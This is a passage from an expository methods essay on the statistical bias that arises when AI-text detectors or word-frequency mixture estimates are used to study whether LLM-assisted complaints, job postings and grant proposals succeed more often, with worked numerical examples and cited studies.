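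Misses can create the opposite illusion, making LLM assistance seem to hurt when there is no true gap. Suppose half of the 10,000 messages are LLM-assisted and both kinds again succeed 38% of the time. Good writers use ChatGPT only to tidy a nearly finished draft, and the detector misses most of these messages. Weak writers have ChatGPT write everything, and the detector usually catches it. If the 3,000 LLM-assisted messages it catches succeed 36% of the time, the 2,000 it misses succeed 41% of the time, and its false positive rate is 1%, flagged messages will succeed about 2.8 percentage points less often than unflagged ones.

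In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) found selective misses like these in real data. He had a small language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. In every group of comparable postings, the model wrongly flagged under 1% of the non-remote jobs, so researchers who checked only its flags would have trusted it. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay premium for remote jobs was about 9% with the model's labels and about 15% after correction.

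Farahat then kept the number of misses the same but chose the missed postings at random. About two thirds of the bias disappeared, so which postings the model missed mattered more than how many. When the treatment is rare and errors are random, false positives cause most of the bias. He calculates that misses cause more of it once the missed and caught cases differ in the outcome by about half the size of the effect. Since detectors miss lightly edited text much more often than fully generated text, a study of LLM-assisted messages could easily exceed that threshold.

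Controls remove differential error only if they capture its cause. If a detector errs more on short messages, and short messages fail more often, comparing messages of similar length removes that error. Polish is harder to deal with because it is also one of the main ways an LLM might help, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Farahat's paper also shows that labelling errors can change whose benefit an estimate describes. When an effect varies between people, an ordinary regression gives more weight to the effect on the smaller group. When 13% of job postings were remote, the effect for those already remote jobs got 81% of the weight. If few customers use an LLM, the estimate mostly describes the gain for those who do, not what other customers would gain by starting. A detector that misses many users makes their group look smaller, so the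 regression gives the effect on them still more weight.

### Dropping messages with uncertain scores

A researcher might keep only messages with very high or very low detector scores. This usually makes both labels more accurate, which reduces attenuation. But many of the messages she drops are likely to be human drafts that an LLM edited, so the remaining flagged group consists mostly of fully generated text. She can then say little about the effect of LLM editing, which may be more common than full generation. Lightly edited messages with very low scores still remain in the human group.

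Dropping messages can also change the human group. In the example with 1,900 polished human messages, suppose half of them have middling scores and all the plain ones have low scores. Dropping the 950 with middling scores lowers the success rate of human-written messages from 38% to 36.7%. Even if every remaining label is correct and the remaining LLM-assisted messages still succeed 38% of the time, they appear to have a 1.3-point advantage. The researcher should report how often the dropped messages succeed and repeat the analysis with different cut-offs to see how much the estimate depends on which messages she left out.

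### With an instrument, the estimate is too large

An instrument is meant to address selection into use, but it does not correct wrong labels. In the earlier hypothetical example, 12% of complaints from well-connected areas and 8% of the others were LLM-assisted. Dividing the 0.4-point difference in relief by that 4-point difference in use gave an effect of 10 points.

A detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 8.08% of complaints from well-connected areas and 5.72% of the others. The difference in measured use falls from 4 points to 2.36, while the difference in relief stays at 0.4. The estimated effect rises to 16.9 points. In general,

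estimated effect = true effect / (sensitivity − false positive rate),

which here means multiplying by 1/0.59, or about 1.7. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, prove this for errors unrelated to the instrument or the outcome.

The same detector can therefore make a simple comparison understate the effect and an instrumental-variable estimate overstate it. If 10% of complaints are LLM-assisted and the true effect is 10 points, a simple comparison without selection bias would give 8.3 points, while an instrumental-variable estimate would be 16.9. Wrong labels alone could produce this twofold difference. A researcher who overlooked them might conclude that the simple comparison was too low because people who struggle with writing are more likely to use ChatGPT.

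The direction of the error is also uncertain if the detector's accuracy varies with the instrument. If the false positive rate were 2% in less connected areas and still 1% in well-connected ones, the estimate would rise to 27.8 points. If it were 4% in well-connected areas and 1% elsewhere, the estimate would fall to 8 points. In *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables*, Haider and Stephens (2020) show that such variation is common in survey data. They classified people as above or below an earnings threshold, once from tax records and once from survey answers. When they moved the threshold, the share of people above it whom the survey wrongly placed below rose from 6.8% to 14.9%. A detector's accuracy might vary because people in well-connected areas use newer models, which it misses more often.

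Wrong labels do less harm if we only want to know whether there is any effect. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) points out that the usual instrumental-variable test of a zero effect remains valid, because the top of the fraction, the 0.4-point difference in relief, doesn't involve authorship labels. That difference is also a lower limit on the size of the effect. DiTraglia and García-Jimeno show that, if error rates do not vary with the instrument, the true effect lies between 0.4 points and the inflated 16.9. That range is too wide for most purposes, but knowing more about the detector narrows it. If its sensitivity is at least 40% and its false positive rate is 1%, the effect is at least 6.6 points.

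### Correcting with known error rates

If errors are non-differential and the researcher knows both error rates, she can reverse the attenuation. She first estimates the true share of LLM-assisted messages:

LLM-assisted share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

From that she calculates A and B, and then divides the observed gap by A + B − 1.

She can measure the detector's false positive rate on messages written before ChatGPT, but she can't measure its sensitivity, which heavily affects the result. In the following table, the detector flags 30.5% of messages, the false positive rate is 1%, and the observed gap is 7.0 points.

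| Assumed sensitivity | Implied share of LLM-assisted messages | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 31% | 7.2 points |
| 74% | 40% | 8.4 points |
| 60% | 50% | 10.0 points |
| 50% | 60% | 12.6 points |
| 40% | 76% | 20.5 points |

The earlier rough estimates of Pangram's sensitivity for complaints were 74% and 50%, depending on how many complaints are edited drafts. Lowering the sensitivity from 74% to 50% raises the corrected gap from 8.4 to 12.6 points. Using the 97% that good detectors score on fully generated text would leave the gap almost uncorrected.

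Battaglia and colleagues offer a correction that requires an estimate only of false positives, which a researcher can get by checking a sample of flagged messages. Farahat points out that the correction implicitly assumes as many misses as false positives. That is reasonable for some classifiers, but not for a detector tuned to avoid false accusations. In the example where half of 10,000 messages are LLM-assisted, the detector wrongly flags 50 messages and misses 2,000. Assuming only 50 misses would raise the estimate from 7.0 to 7.1 points, when the true gap is 10.

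A researcher who doesn't know the sensitivity can report bounds instead. When errors are non-differential, the observed gap is the lower bound. The upper bound comes from ruling out impossible values, such as a negative success rate for human-written messages. With the figures in the table and a known false positive rate of 1%, the true gap could be between about 7 and about 50 points. If she can defend a sensitivity of at least 50%, the upper bound drops to 12.6 points. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (2021) develops similar bounds for studies with an instrument, starting from a known upper limit on the share of wrong labels.

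### Correcting with a validation sample

The more robust corrections use a validation sample, a small set of cases for which the researcher knows the true value as well as the machine's label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that makes no assumptions about the machine-learning model. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives its formula for an average:

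estimate = average prediction in the full dataset + average of (true value − prediction) in the validation sample.

Suppose a detector flags 30.5% of a million complaints. In a random sample of 2,000 whose authorship is known, it also flags 30.5%, but 50% are LLM-assisted. The detector's estimate is 19.5 points too low in the sample, so adding 19.5 points to its estimate for the full dataset gives a corrected estimate of 50%. A researcher can correct the number of LLM-assisted complaints that won relief in the same way, and she can calculate the success rates from the two corrected figures. The method also handles differential error, because she measures the detector's mistakes separately among successes and failures.

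Several methods build on this idea. Kluger (2026), in *An approach for reliably leveraging machine learning predictions in subsequent statistical analyses*, presents an extension for explanatory variables with machine-made values, such as authorship labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces design-based supervised learning for predicted outcomes, which would suit a study that used a model to judge whether a reply was favourable. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) proposes a maximum likelihood adjustment for either explanatory variables or outcomes. It combines automatic labels for every case with hand-made labels for a few, and can correct both systematic and random errors.

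The validation sample must include unflagged messages, or it cannot reveal misses. Misses can be hard to find. In the example with polished human messages, only 200 of the 9,643 unflagged messages were LLM-assisted, so 1,000 randomly chosen ones would contain about 21. Farahat therefore recommends sampling more heavily where misses are most likely. He also recommends hiding the outcome from the people who check the labels. In his data, a reader who could see the salary seemed to let it influence which jobs he labelled remote, although the evidence was not conclusive.

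Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers who use LLM-made labels must collect a validation sample. Their estimates varied in size, statistical significance and even sign when they labelled the same texts with different models and prompts. Choosing between detectors raises the same problem. Pangram and GPTZero treat LLM-polished text so differently that switching detectors could move thousands of edited messages between authorship groups.

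### Why nobody can label authorship by reading

Ludwig and colleagues assume that the researcher has a way of measuring the truth that she would trust if she could apply it to every text, usually by having an expert read each one carefully. This works for a bill's policy area or a speech's tone because the answer is in the text. If two experts disagree about whether a speech is hostile to immigrants, they can refine their definition and read the speech again.

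Authorship depends on how someone produced the text, which the text itself may not show. A customer could write "I was charged twice on 3 May and request a refund" herself or copy it from ChatGPT. The two complaints would be identical, so no reader could label both correctly, however clear the definition. An expert's judgements, like those of the admissions officers, would also be error-prone, and treating them as the truth would correct the detector towards the expert's guesses. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* warns that these methods depend on accurate reference labels, which may be impossible to get in some settings.

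Using several detectors does not solve this problem. If their errors were independent given true authorship, three informative detectors would be enough to work out how many messages were LLM-assisted and how accurate each detector was. In a 2026 lecture, *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan argue that this assumption is not credible for LLM labels. They cite a study in which, when two models both answered a benchmark question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Authorship detectors are likely to share errors too, since a complaint in which ChatGPT changed only three words gives every detector little evidence of LLM use.

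### Borrowing true labels from other messages

A researcher can still get true labels for messages outside her dataset. She might pay volunteers to write complaints while software records their use of ChatGPT, then run the detector on those complaints. Dell and Rambachan describe two assumptions, either of which would let her apply the results to the original data. The first is that the same share of flagged messages is LLM-assisted in both samples. The second is that the detector has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both. Unless the detector is perfect, both assumptions can hold only if LLM use is equally common in the two samples.

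Choosing the wrong assumption can produce a large error. Suppose half of the volunteers' complaints are LLM-assisted but only 10% of the real complaints are, and the detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1% in both samples. Among the volunteers, 98.4% of flagged and 28.8% of unflagged complaints are LLM-assisted. Applying those percentages to the real complaints would give an estimate of 34% LLM-assisted. Using the volunteers' error rates instead gives the correct 10%.

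Dell and Rambachan recommend assuming stable error rates when the thing being measured produces the signal, as when a burned field changes a satellite image. Authorship meets this condition because how someone writes a message affects its wording and therefore its score. But volunteers may use different models than real customers do, or accept more of ChatGPT's suggestions, and the detector's sensitivity will then differ between the two groups. Researchers also can't check whether the detector's errors are related to success unless the volunteers' complaints go to real banks.

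The researcher can answer part of that question using messages from before ChatGPT, since their outcomes are on record. In the example with polished human writing, she would find that the old messages the detector wrongly flagged succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 37.9% for the rest. She could then tell that false flags make LLM-assisted messages look more successful than they are. But she could not learn from the old messages how often undetected LLM-assisted messages succeed.

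She can calculate how selective the detector's misses would have to be to overturn her result. In the earlier case, half of the messages are LLM-assisted, sensitivity is 60% and the observed gap is 7.0 points. Assuming false flags are unrelated to success, the true gap could be zero only if the LLM-assisted messages the detector caught succeeded about 12 points more often than those it missed. That would be a large difference, but it is possible if the missed messages are mostly light edits and the caught ones mostly full rewrites.

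## Estimating LLM use in groups of messages and relating it to success

A researcher may be able to estimate how many complaints are LLM-assisted without knowing which ones are. The word "meticulous" in one complaint is weak evidence of who wrote it, but if the word suddenly becomes ten times as common across 10,000 complaints, people are probably writing with LLMs. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo et al., 2024) uses such shifts to estimate alpha (α), the fraction of text in a collection that a model wrote or substantially modified. By estimating α separately for successful and failed messages, a researcher can compare the success rates of LLM-assisted and other messages without labelling any message by authorship.

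### How the mixture method works

Liang and colleagues studied peer reviews for machine learning conferences. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, and had an LLM write others from the same instructions that human reviewers get. In each collection they counted how many sentences contained each adjective. Treating the words as independent of one another, they could then calculate P(x), the probability of a sentence x in human text, and Q(x), its probability in LLM text. They modelled newer reviews as a mixture,

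(1 − α) × P + α × Q,

and chose the α under which the sentences they observed were most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and the quantity to maximize is

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(xᵢ) + α × Q(xᵢ)], summed over all sentences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the words "formally" and "told" matter. "Formally" appears in 2% of human sentences and 12% of LLM sentences, and "told" in 20% and 10%. The researcher has 10,000 new sentences:

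| The sentence contains | Human text | LLM text | Observed | Expected if α = 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.4% | 1.2% | 55 | 55 |
| Only "formally" | 1.6% | 10.8% | 345 | 335 |
| Only "told" | 19.6% | 8.8% | 1,795 | 1,755 |
| Neither | 78.4% | 79.2% | 7,805 | 7,855 |

"Formally" appears in 4% of the new sentences, a fifth of the way from 2% to 12%, so this word alone would give an α of 20%. "Told" appears in 18.5%, which alone would give an α of 15%. With both words, the likelihood is highest at an α of about 19%, which is closer to the estimate from "formally" because that word separates the two kinds of text more sharply.

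To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and LLM reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% LLM text. Their estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for two conferences and within 2.4 points for a third. The best detector they tried was off by up to 11.2 points on the same task.

In these tests, the researchers generated the LLM text with their own prompts, and real users may prompt differently. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two teams got different estimates of LLM use in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, 18% and 35%, because they had generated their LLM text with different prompts and models.

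α also misses most light editing. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human reviews, α barely rose. When ChatGPT expanded bullet points into full reviews, α closely matched the true share of expanded reviews. A customer who has ChatGPT fix her spelling has sent an LLM-assisted complaint, but it adds almost nothing to α.

### Estimates for complaints and other writing

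In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to CFPB complaints, press releases and job postings. For the complaints, they took the human word frequencies from 2021 and estimated α from up to 2,000 complaints a month. According to the prompts in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), they imitated real use by having an LLM compress complaints into outlines and then expand the outlines. On mixtures of known composition, the errors stayed below 3.3 points. The table adds two results from the earlier study of peer reviews.

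| Type of writing | α before ChatGPT | α afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB complaints | 1.5% | 15.3% (August 2023), 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 24.3% (December 2023), 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 2–3% | 16.4% (December 2023), 16.5% (September 2024) |
| LinkedIn job postings by firms with few vacancies | 0–2% | 6–10% (July 2023) |
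| United Nations press releases | – | 10.1% (third quarter of 2023), 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |
| Reviews for the conference ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% (2024 conference) |
| Reviews for Nature journals | Near zero | No significant rise |

The levelling-off from late 2023 may mean that few new people took up LLMs. It could also mean that newer models write less like the LLM text Liang and colleagues used as a reference, in which case α would miss more of their output.

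Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use without LLM reference text. They take words that became much more common after ChatGPT and use 2018–2022 data to project what share of papers would contain at least one of them if no one used LLMs. If that projection is p and the observed share is q, at least (q − p) / (1 − p) of the papers are LLM-assisted. For the word "these" in biomedical abstracts from December 2025, p is 33% and q is 50%, so the share is at least 25%. Larger sets of words give higher minimums, and Holzwarth and colleagues use the highest reliable one as their estimate. It rose continually from early 2023, reaching 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers in December 2025. These figures are for scientists rather than bank customers, but they are a reason not to assume that LLM use in complaints stayed at its 2024 level.

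### Why α is higher than the share a detector flags

Shin and colleagues ran a commercial detector on CFPB complaints and counted those with an AI score of at least 99%, which made up 9.8% of complaints in March 2024. α was then on its plateau, between 15.3% and 17.7%, so it was probably about 16% or 17%.

The strict threshold could explain the whole gap. In their preprint, Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit 100 old complaints and scored the results. The median score was 99.69%, but a quarter of the complaints scored 95.65% or less. A 99% threshold therefore missed between a quarter and half of them. If it missed the same share of real LLM-assisted complaints, and false positives were negligible, 9.8% flagged would mean that 13% to 20% were LLM-assisted.

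The two figures also measure different things. Shin and colleagues' figure is a share of complaints, while α is a share of sentences, which gives long complaints more weight. If 10% of complaints came entirely from an LLM and were twice as long as the rest, they would contain 18% of all sentences. ChatGPT lengthened the complaints that Shin and colleagues had it edit for their first two experiments. However, LLM-assisted complaints also contain sentences the customers wrote themselves, which lowers α. The small α estimated for complaints from before ChatGPT suggests that about 1.5 percentage points of the later α may be error.

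Shin and colleagues dropped complaints under 500 characters because their detector could not score them, and this difference between the studies probably has the opposite effect. If people rarely use an LLM for very short complaints, including them would have lowered the flagged share below 9.8%.

### Comparing successful and failed messages

Suppose that 40% of 10,000 messages succeed, and that α is 18% among the successes and 14% among the failures. If we treat α as the share of messages that are LLM-assisted, we can fill in the whole table:

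| | LLM-assisted | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 720 | 3,280 | 4,000 |
| Failed | 840 | 5,160 | 6,000 |
| Success rate | 46.2% | 38.9% | 40% |

LLM-assisted messages succeed 7.3 points more often, although nobody knows which 1,560 messages they are. Writing αₛ for α among the successes and α_f for α among the failures, the odds ratio is

[αₛ / (1 − αₛ)] / [α_f / (1 − α_f)] = (0.18 / 0.82) / (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 1.35.

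The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, are therefore 35% higher for LLM-assisted messages. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic when they compare smoking rates among lung cancer patients and healthy people. The odds ratio does not depend on the overall success rate, so a researcher could calculate it from a random sample of successes and a separate random sample of failures. To get the success rates of assisted and unassisted messages, she also needs the overall success rate, which is 40% here.

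Errors that affect both groups equally have little effect on the comparison. If unsuitable LLM reference text had halved both estimates, the true shares would be 36% and 28%. The success rate of LLM-assisted messages would still be 46.2%, and that of human-written ones would be 37.2% instead of 38.9%. Errors in opposite directions matter much more. If α were 2 points too high among the successes and 2 points too low among the failures, the true share would be 16% in both groups and there would be no gap. Errors of that size are within the 3.3 points that Liang and colleagues found for complaints.

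### Successful people may already write differently

Using the same human word frequencies for both groups is likely to produce opposite errors in their estimates. Suppose that before ChatGPT, "formally" appeared in 2.3% of sentences in successful complaints and 1.8% in failed ones, or 2.0% overall, and that it appears in 12% of LLM sentences. Suppose also that an LLM now writes 15% of the text in both groups, so LLM use has no relation to success. "Formally" will then appear in 3.76% of sentences in successful complaints and 3.33% in failed ones. If the researcher uses the overall 2.0% for both groups, the estimate of α is 17.6% for successes and 13.3% for failures. A difference of half a percentage point in how often people used one word has produced almost the same difference in α as in the example above.

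Successful complaints already differed from failed ones before ChatGPT. In their pilot study, Shin and colleagues used complaints from before 2022. Participants' willingness to offer compensation averaged 4.75 out of 7 for complaints that had won monetary relief and 4.20 for the others. The participants may have responded to the facts instead of the wording, but facts also change word frequencies, since a customer with a receipt is more likely to write "attached".

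The researcher should therefore fit the human word frequencies separately to old successes and old failures. In the example, this gives the correct 15% in both groups. She should also have the LLM rewrite old complaints from each group, because a rewritten complaint keeps much of its original content. As a check, she can estimate α for each outcome in messages from just before ChatGPT that she didn't use for fitting. Both estimates should be close to zero, and any difference between them suggests that the later comparison may be biased. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) similarly makes a separate pre-LLM estimate for each group when it compares LLM use in review papers and other papers.

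Separate frequencies from 2021 can still be wrong for 2024. They describe everyone who complained in 2021, but the human text of 2024 comes only from people who still write for themselves. If customers who struggle with English have moved to ChatGPT, the remaining human complaints will be more polished than those of 2021, and some of that polish will count towards α. People may also have picked up words from LLMs or started to avoid those words, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger. Readers may change too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) find that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of quality in scientific papers. If banks stop rewarding polished language for that reason, successful human-written complaints will no longer look like those of 2021.

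The complainants have probably changed too. The bureau received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2025 (CFPB, 2026), and many of the published ones may be copies. By one fraud commentator's own count, 43% came from templates that people bought or downloaded (Frank on Fraud, *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*). The mixture method treats every text as independent, so if one person wrote a template with ChatGPT and 5,000 others sent it, the method counts it 5,000 times when estimating α. If banks refuse most of these complaints, α will be high among failed complaints for reasons unrelated to how well LLMs persuade. Removing near-identical texts before fitting would reduce this problem.

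### Sentences and messages

The calculation with 18% and 14% treated α as a share of messages, but Liang and colleagues estimate a share of sentences. Suppose that 20% of successful messages and 20% of failed ones are LLM-assisted, so that assisted messages succeed exactly as often as the rest. If the model wrote 90% of the sentences in the assisted messages that succeeded and 70% in those that failed, α will still be 18% and 14%. The gap comes from how much of each assisted message the model wrote. That might mean that heavy use works better than light use, or that people with strong cases let ChatGPT write more.

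A researcher can instead use whole messages as the unit, which also worked well in the tests on peer reviews. However, a half-edited message fits neither the human nor the LLM word frequencies. A researcher could also estimate the share of messages with any sign of LLM use, as Holzwarth and colleagues do for papers, but longer messages are more likely to show such signs because their authors have more occasions to use an LLM and its typical words have more room to appear. In the methods sections of biomedical papers from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 54% of entire sections showed signs of LLM use, but only 32% of random 255-word extracts did. If successful complaints are longer than failed ones, they could show more LLM use for this reason alone. Comparing extracts of equal length is fairer, although it misses LLM use elsewhere in the message.

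### Selection into use remains

If the word frequencies and the unit of analysis are right, the comparison gives the same gap in success that we would find with perfect authorship labels. It does not show whether LLM use caused the gap, because people choose whether to use an LLM.

Liang and colleagues met this problem when they split peer reviews into groups. α was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews from reviewers who reported low confidence, and in reviews from those who seldom replied to the papers' authors. The researchers could not tell whether LLM use made reviewers less engaged, because overworked reviewers might both use ChatGPT and skip the discussion. Similarly, customers with well-documented cases might be more willing to spend time improving a complaint with ChatGPT.

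The researcher can estimate α separately for each outcome within narrower groups, such as complaints about credit-report errors in one month, and average the differences between outcomes. Each group needs enough text for two estimates, because estimates from small samples are noisy. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimate α for each grant proposal and relate it to funding success, which lets them compare proposals by the same scientist.

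### Why regional averages can mislead

If banks grant more relief in regions where α is higher, it doesn't follow that people who use LLMs are more likely to get relief. A relationship between regional averages can differ from the relationship among individuals, and inferring the second from the first is called the ecological fallacy.

Liang and colleagues found that, in the third quarter of 2024, α was 19.9% for complaints from areas with fewer college graduates and 17.4% for those from areas with more. Suppose, in round numbers, that the shares of LLM-assisted complaints are 20% and 17%, that human-written complaints win relief 36% of the time in the less educated areas and 40% in the others, and that using an LLM adds 5 percentage points everywhere. Overall relief is then 37.0% in the less educated areas and 40.9% in the others, so LLM use is 3 points higher where relief is 3.9 points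 lower. Anyone who read this as the effect on individuals would conclude that using an LLM lowers a customer's chance of relief by about 128 percentage points, which is impossible, when it actually raises that chance by 5 points.

The same figures do not show that less educated people use LLMs more. Suppose graduates make up 20% of complainants in one area, and 60% of those graduates use an LLM, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall use is then 20%. In another area, graduates make up 50% of complainants, and 26% of those graduates use an LLM, compared with 8% of everyone else, so overall use is 17%. The area with a smaller share of graduates has more LLM use, although graduates use LLMs more than others in both areas.

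Comparing each area with itself removes the effect of differences between areas that don't change over time. Shin and colleagues do this for zip codes in their preprint, and estimate that relief would be 10.4 points higher in a month when the detector flagged all of a zip code's complaints than in a month when it flagged none. This particular comparison does not control for the type of complaint. If residents began filing more of a type of complaint that often wins relief and is often written with ChatGPT, relief and LLM use would rise together even if the LLM had no effect.

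An area's averages alone usually can't show whether LLM-assisted complaints succeed more often. If 20% of an area's complaints are LLM-assisted and 37% win relief, the LLM-assisted ones might all have succeeded or all have failed, so the success rate of human-written complaints could be anywhere from 21% to 46%. Estimating α separately for the area's successful and failed complaints would narrow these ranges by showing how LLM use and relief are related within the area.

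## When responses are missing, only successes are kept, or a proxy stands in

To compare LLM use among successful and failed messages, a researcher needs a collection that contains both and shows which is which, but many large collections don't. Chatbot companies have the requests for persuasive writing but not the recipients' decisions. Funding agencies publish only the proposals they accept. Social media sites count likes, which may have little to do with whether anyone changed their mind.

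### What chatbot logs record

In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent it about 2.6 billion messages a day. Chatterji and colleagues classified a sample from about 1.1 million conversations and found that writing fell from 36% of messages in mid-2024 to 24% by mid-2025, which is roughly 600 million messages a day.

The study's categories make it hard to tell how many of these messages were for persuasive writing. It divides writing into editing, personal communication, translation, arguments or summaries, and fiction, so a cover letter and a birthday greeting could both count as personal communication. The study measures satisfaction with a model that also reads the next two messages in the conversation. An employee who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a complaint to HR and then types "perfect, thanks" would probably count as satisfied, even if HR rejects the complaint a week later.

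Public collections of chats also leave out what happened after the conversation. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which looked for signs of learning in such logs, notes that they don't capture users' goals outside the conversation or what users later learned. The logs also can't show whether a bank later paid a refund.

Chat logs can still improve authorship labels. Researchers could take real requests for complaints or cover letters from public logs, generate the requested texts, and test the detector on them instead of guessing how people prompt the model.

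### Why separate totals do not help

Suppose chat logs suggest that 10% of complaints are LLM-assisted, and bank records show that 40% of all complaints win relief. Out of 10,000 complaints, 1,000 are LLM-assisted and 4,000 succeed. As with a single area's averages, both extremes fit those totals:

| | Every LLM-assisted complaint fails | Every LLM-assisted complaint succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-assisted complaints that succeed | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
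| Human-written complaints that succeed | 4,000 of 9,000 (44.4%) | 3,000 of 9,000 (33.3%) |
| Gap | −44.4 points | +66.7 points |

If π is the share of messages that are LLM-assisted and s is the overall success rate, the success rate of LLM-assisted messages lies between

max(0, (π + s − 1) / π) and min(1, s / π).

These limits rule out some success rates for LLM-assisted messages only if those messages outnumber either the failures or the successes. If 80% of complaints were LLM-assisted and 40% of all complaints succeeded, the success rate would be between 25% and 50% for the LLM-assisted complaints, but could be anywhere from 0% to 100% for the human-written ones. Any totals are compatible with equal success rates in the two groups, so they can never show that LLM-assisted messages do better.

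Tracking the overall relief rate over time helps only if nothing else changes it. If LLM use rose from 0% to 10% of complaints and raised each user's chance of relief by 5 percentage points, the overall rate would rise only from 40% to 40.5%. Any other half-point change in the rate would double the estimated effect or cancel it. The number of complaints to the CFPB nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so changes of that size in the relief rate are likely.

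### Linking chats to decisions

A chatbot company and a bank could combine their records without showing them to each other. Chatterji and colleagues did something similar when they studied how ChatGPT use varies by occupation. A vendor supplied public information on the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. The researchers analysed it in a data clean room, a secure system in which neither side can view the other's records. A committee of six coauthors and then the data partner had to approve each analysis, and the partner allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users.

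A study of complaints would need an identifier that both sides hold, such as an email address, and a legal basis for using it. It would also have to compare the texts, because a conversation about a refund doesn't prove that the complaint was LLM-assisted. A customer might ask ChatGPT for a draft and then send her own version.

The limit of 100 would restrict the comparisons. If the link covered 50,000 complaints, 10% of them LLM-assisted and 40% of those successful, there would be 2,000 successful LLM-assisted complaints. Across 50 types of problem, that would average 40 per type, too few to report. A regression inside the clean room could still use these small groups if the partner allowed it to return only the final estimate.

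Complaints that match no ChatGPT conversation may still be LLM-assisted, because the customer may have used Claude or Gemini. If ChatGPT accounted for 60% of LLM-assisted complaints, treating all complaints written without ChatGPT as human-written would have the same effect as using a detector with 60% sensitivity.

### One platform's users are not everyone

Even perfect links would cover only the people who use that chatbot. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared the occupations behind Claude conversations with the American workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of those through Anthropic's business channel, but 3.4% of employment. Food preparation workers accounted for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment.

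Yin and Ogut then tested how much this matters for research that uses chat logs to measure each occupation's exposure to AI. They ran the same regression of employment on exposure ten times, changing only the source of the exposure measure. The estimates differed by a factor of up to 1.9. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 0.12-point fall in employment after 2022 using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and a 0.22-point fall using the latest. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign, although the business estimates were not statistically significant.

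More conversations from the same platform would not correct for differences between its users and complainants as a whole. Suppose LLM help raises the chance of relief by 2 percentage points for fluent writers and by 10 for people who struggle with writing. If 80% of the platform's users are fluent but only half of all complainants are, the average gain is 3.6 points among users and 6 points among all complainants. A larger sample from the platform would estimate the 3.6-point gain more precisely, but it would still not estimate the gain for all complainants.

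Reweighting the two groups to match all complainants would give the right answer here only because users in each group gain as much as non-users in that group would. When Yin and Ogut reweighted their exposure measures to match the workforce, the estimated relationship with employment shrank by 42% for Microsoft Copilot, whose users resembled the workforce more closely, and by 93% for a measure based on Claude. They point out that reweighting does not correct for differences between users and non-users within an occupation. In a study of complaints, people who pay for a chatbot may also be more persistent with their bank than others in the same job.

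### Archives that keep only successes

Research funders publish summaries of the projects they fund. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, collected 221,425 of these abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026. They came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). He counted 68 words and phrases that LLMs overuse:

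| Funder | Abstracts | Per 100,000 words before ChatGPT | Afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 274.7 | 417.1 | 52% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 266.6 | 339.3 | 27% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224.1 | 344.3 | 54% |

Sentence length and abstract length barely changed, so the increase doesn't come from longer texts. It is good evidence that LLM-assisted abstracts are now common among funded projects. But the archive has no rejected proposals, where the same words may have become just as common, so the increase is no evidence that LLM help wins funding.

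Suppose a funder receives 10,000 proposals and funds 2,500, of which 20% are LLM-assisted. What this says about success depends entirely on the missing 7,500:

| LLM-assisted share of rejected proposals | Success rate, LLM-assisted | Success rate, human-written |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 18.2% | 27.6% |

Differences within the archive don't show whether LLM help makes writing more persuasive, either. The overused words increased most in fields close to applied technology and least in the humanities and environmental sciences. Engineers might gain more from LLM help than historians, or they might use it more. By 2026 the rate of these words had fallen well below its peak at the NSF and UKRI but was still rising at the NIH. Naser warns that newer models may use these words less, so the fall needn't mean researchers were using LLMs less.

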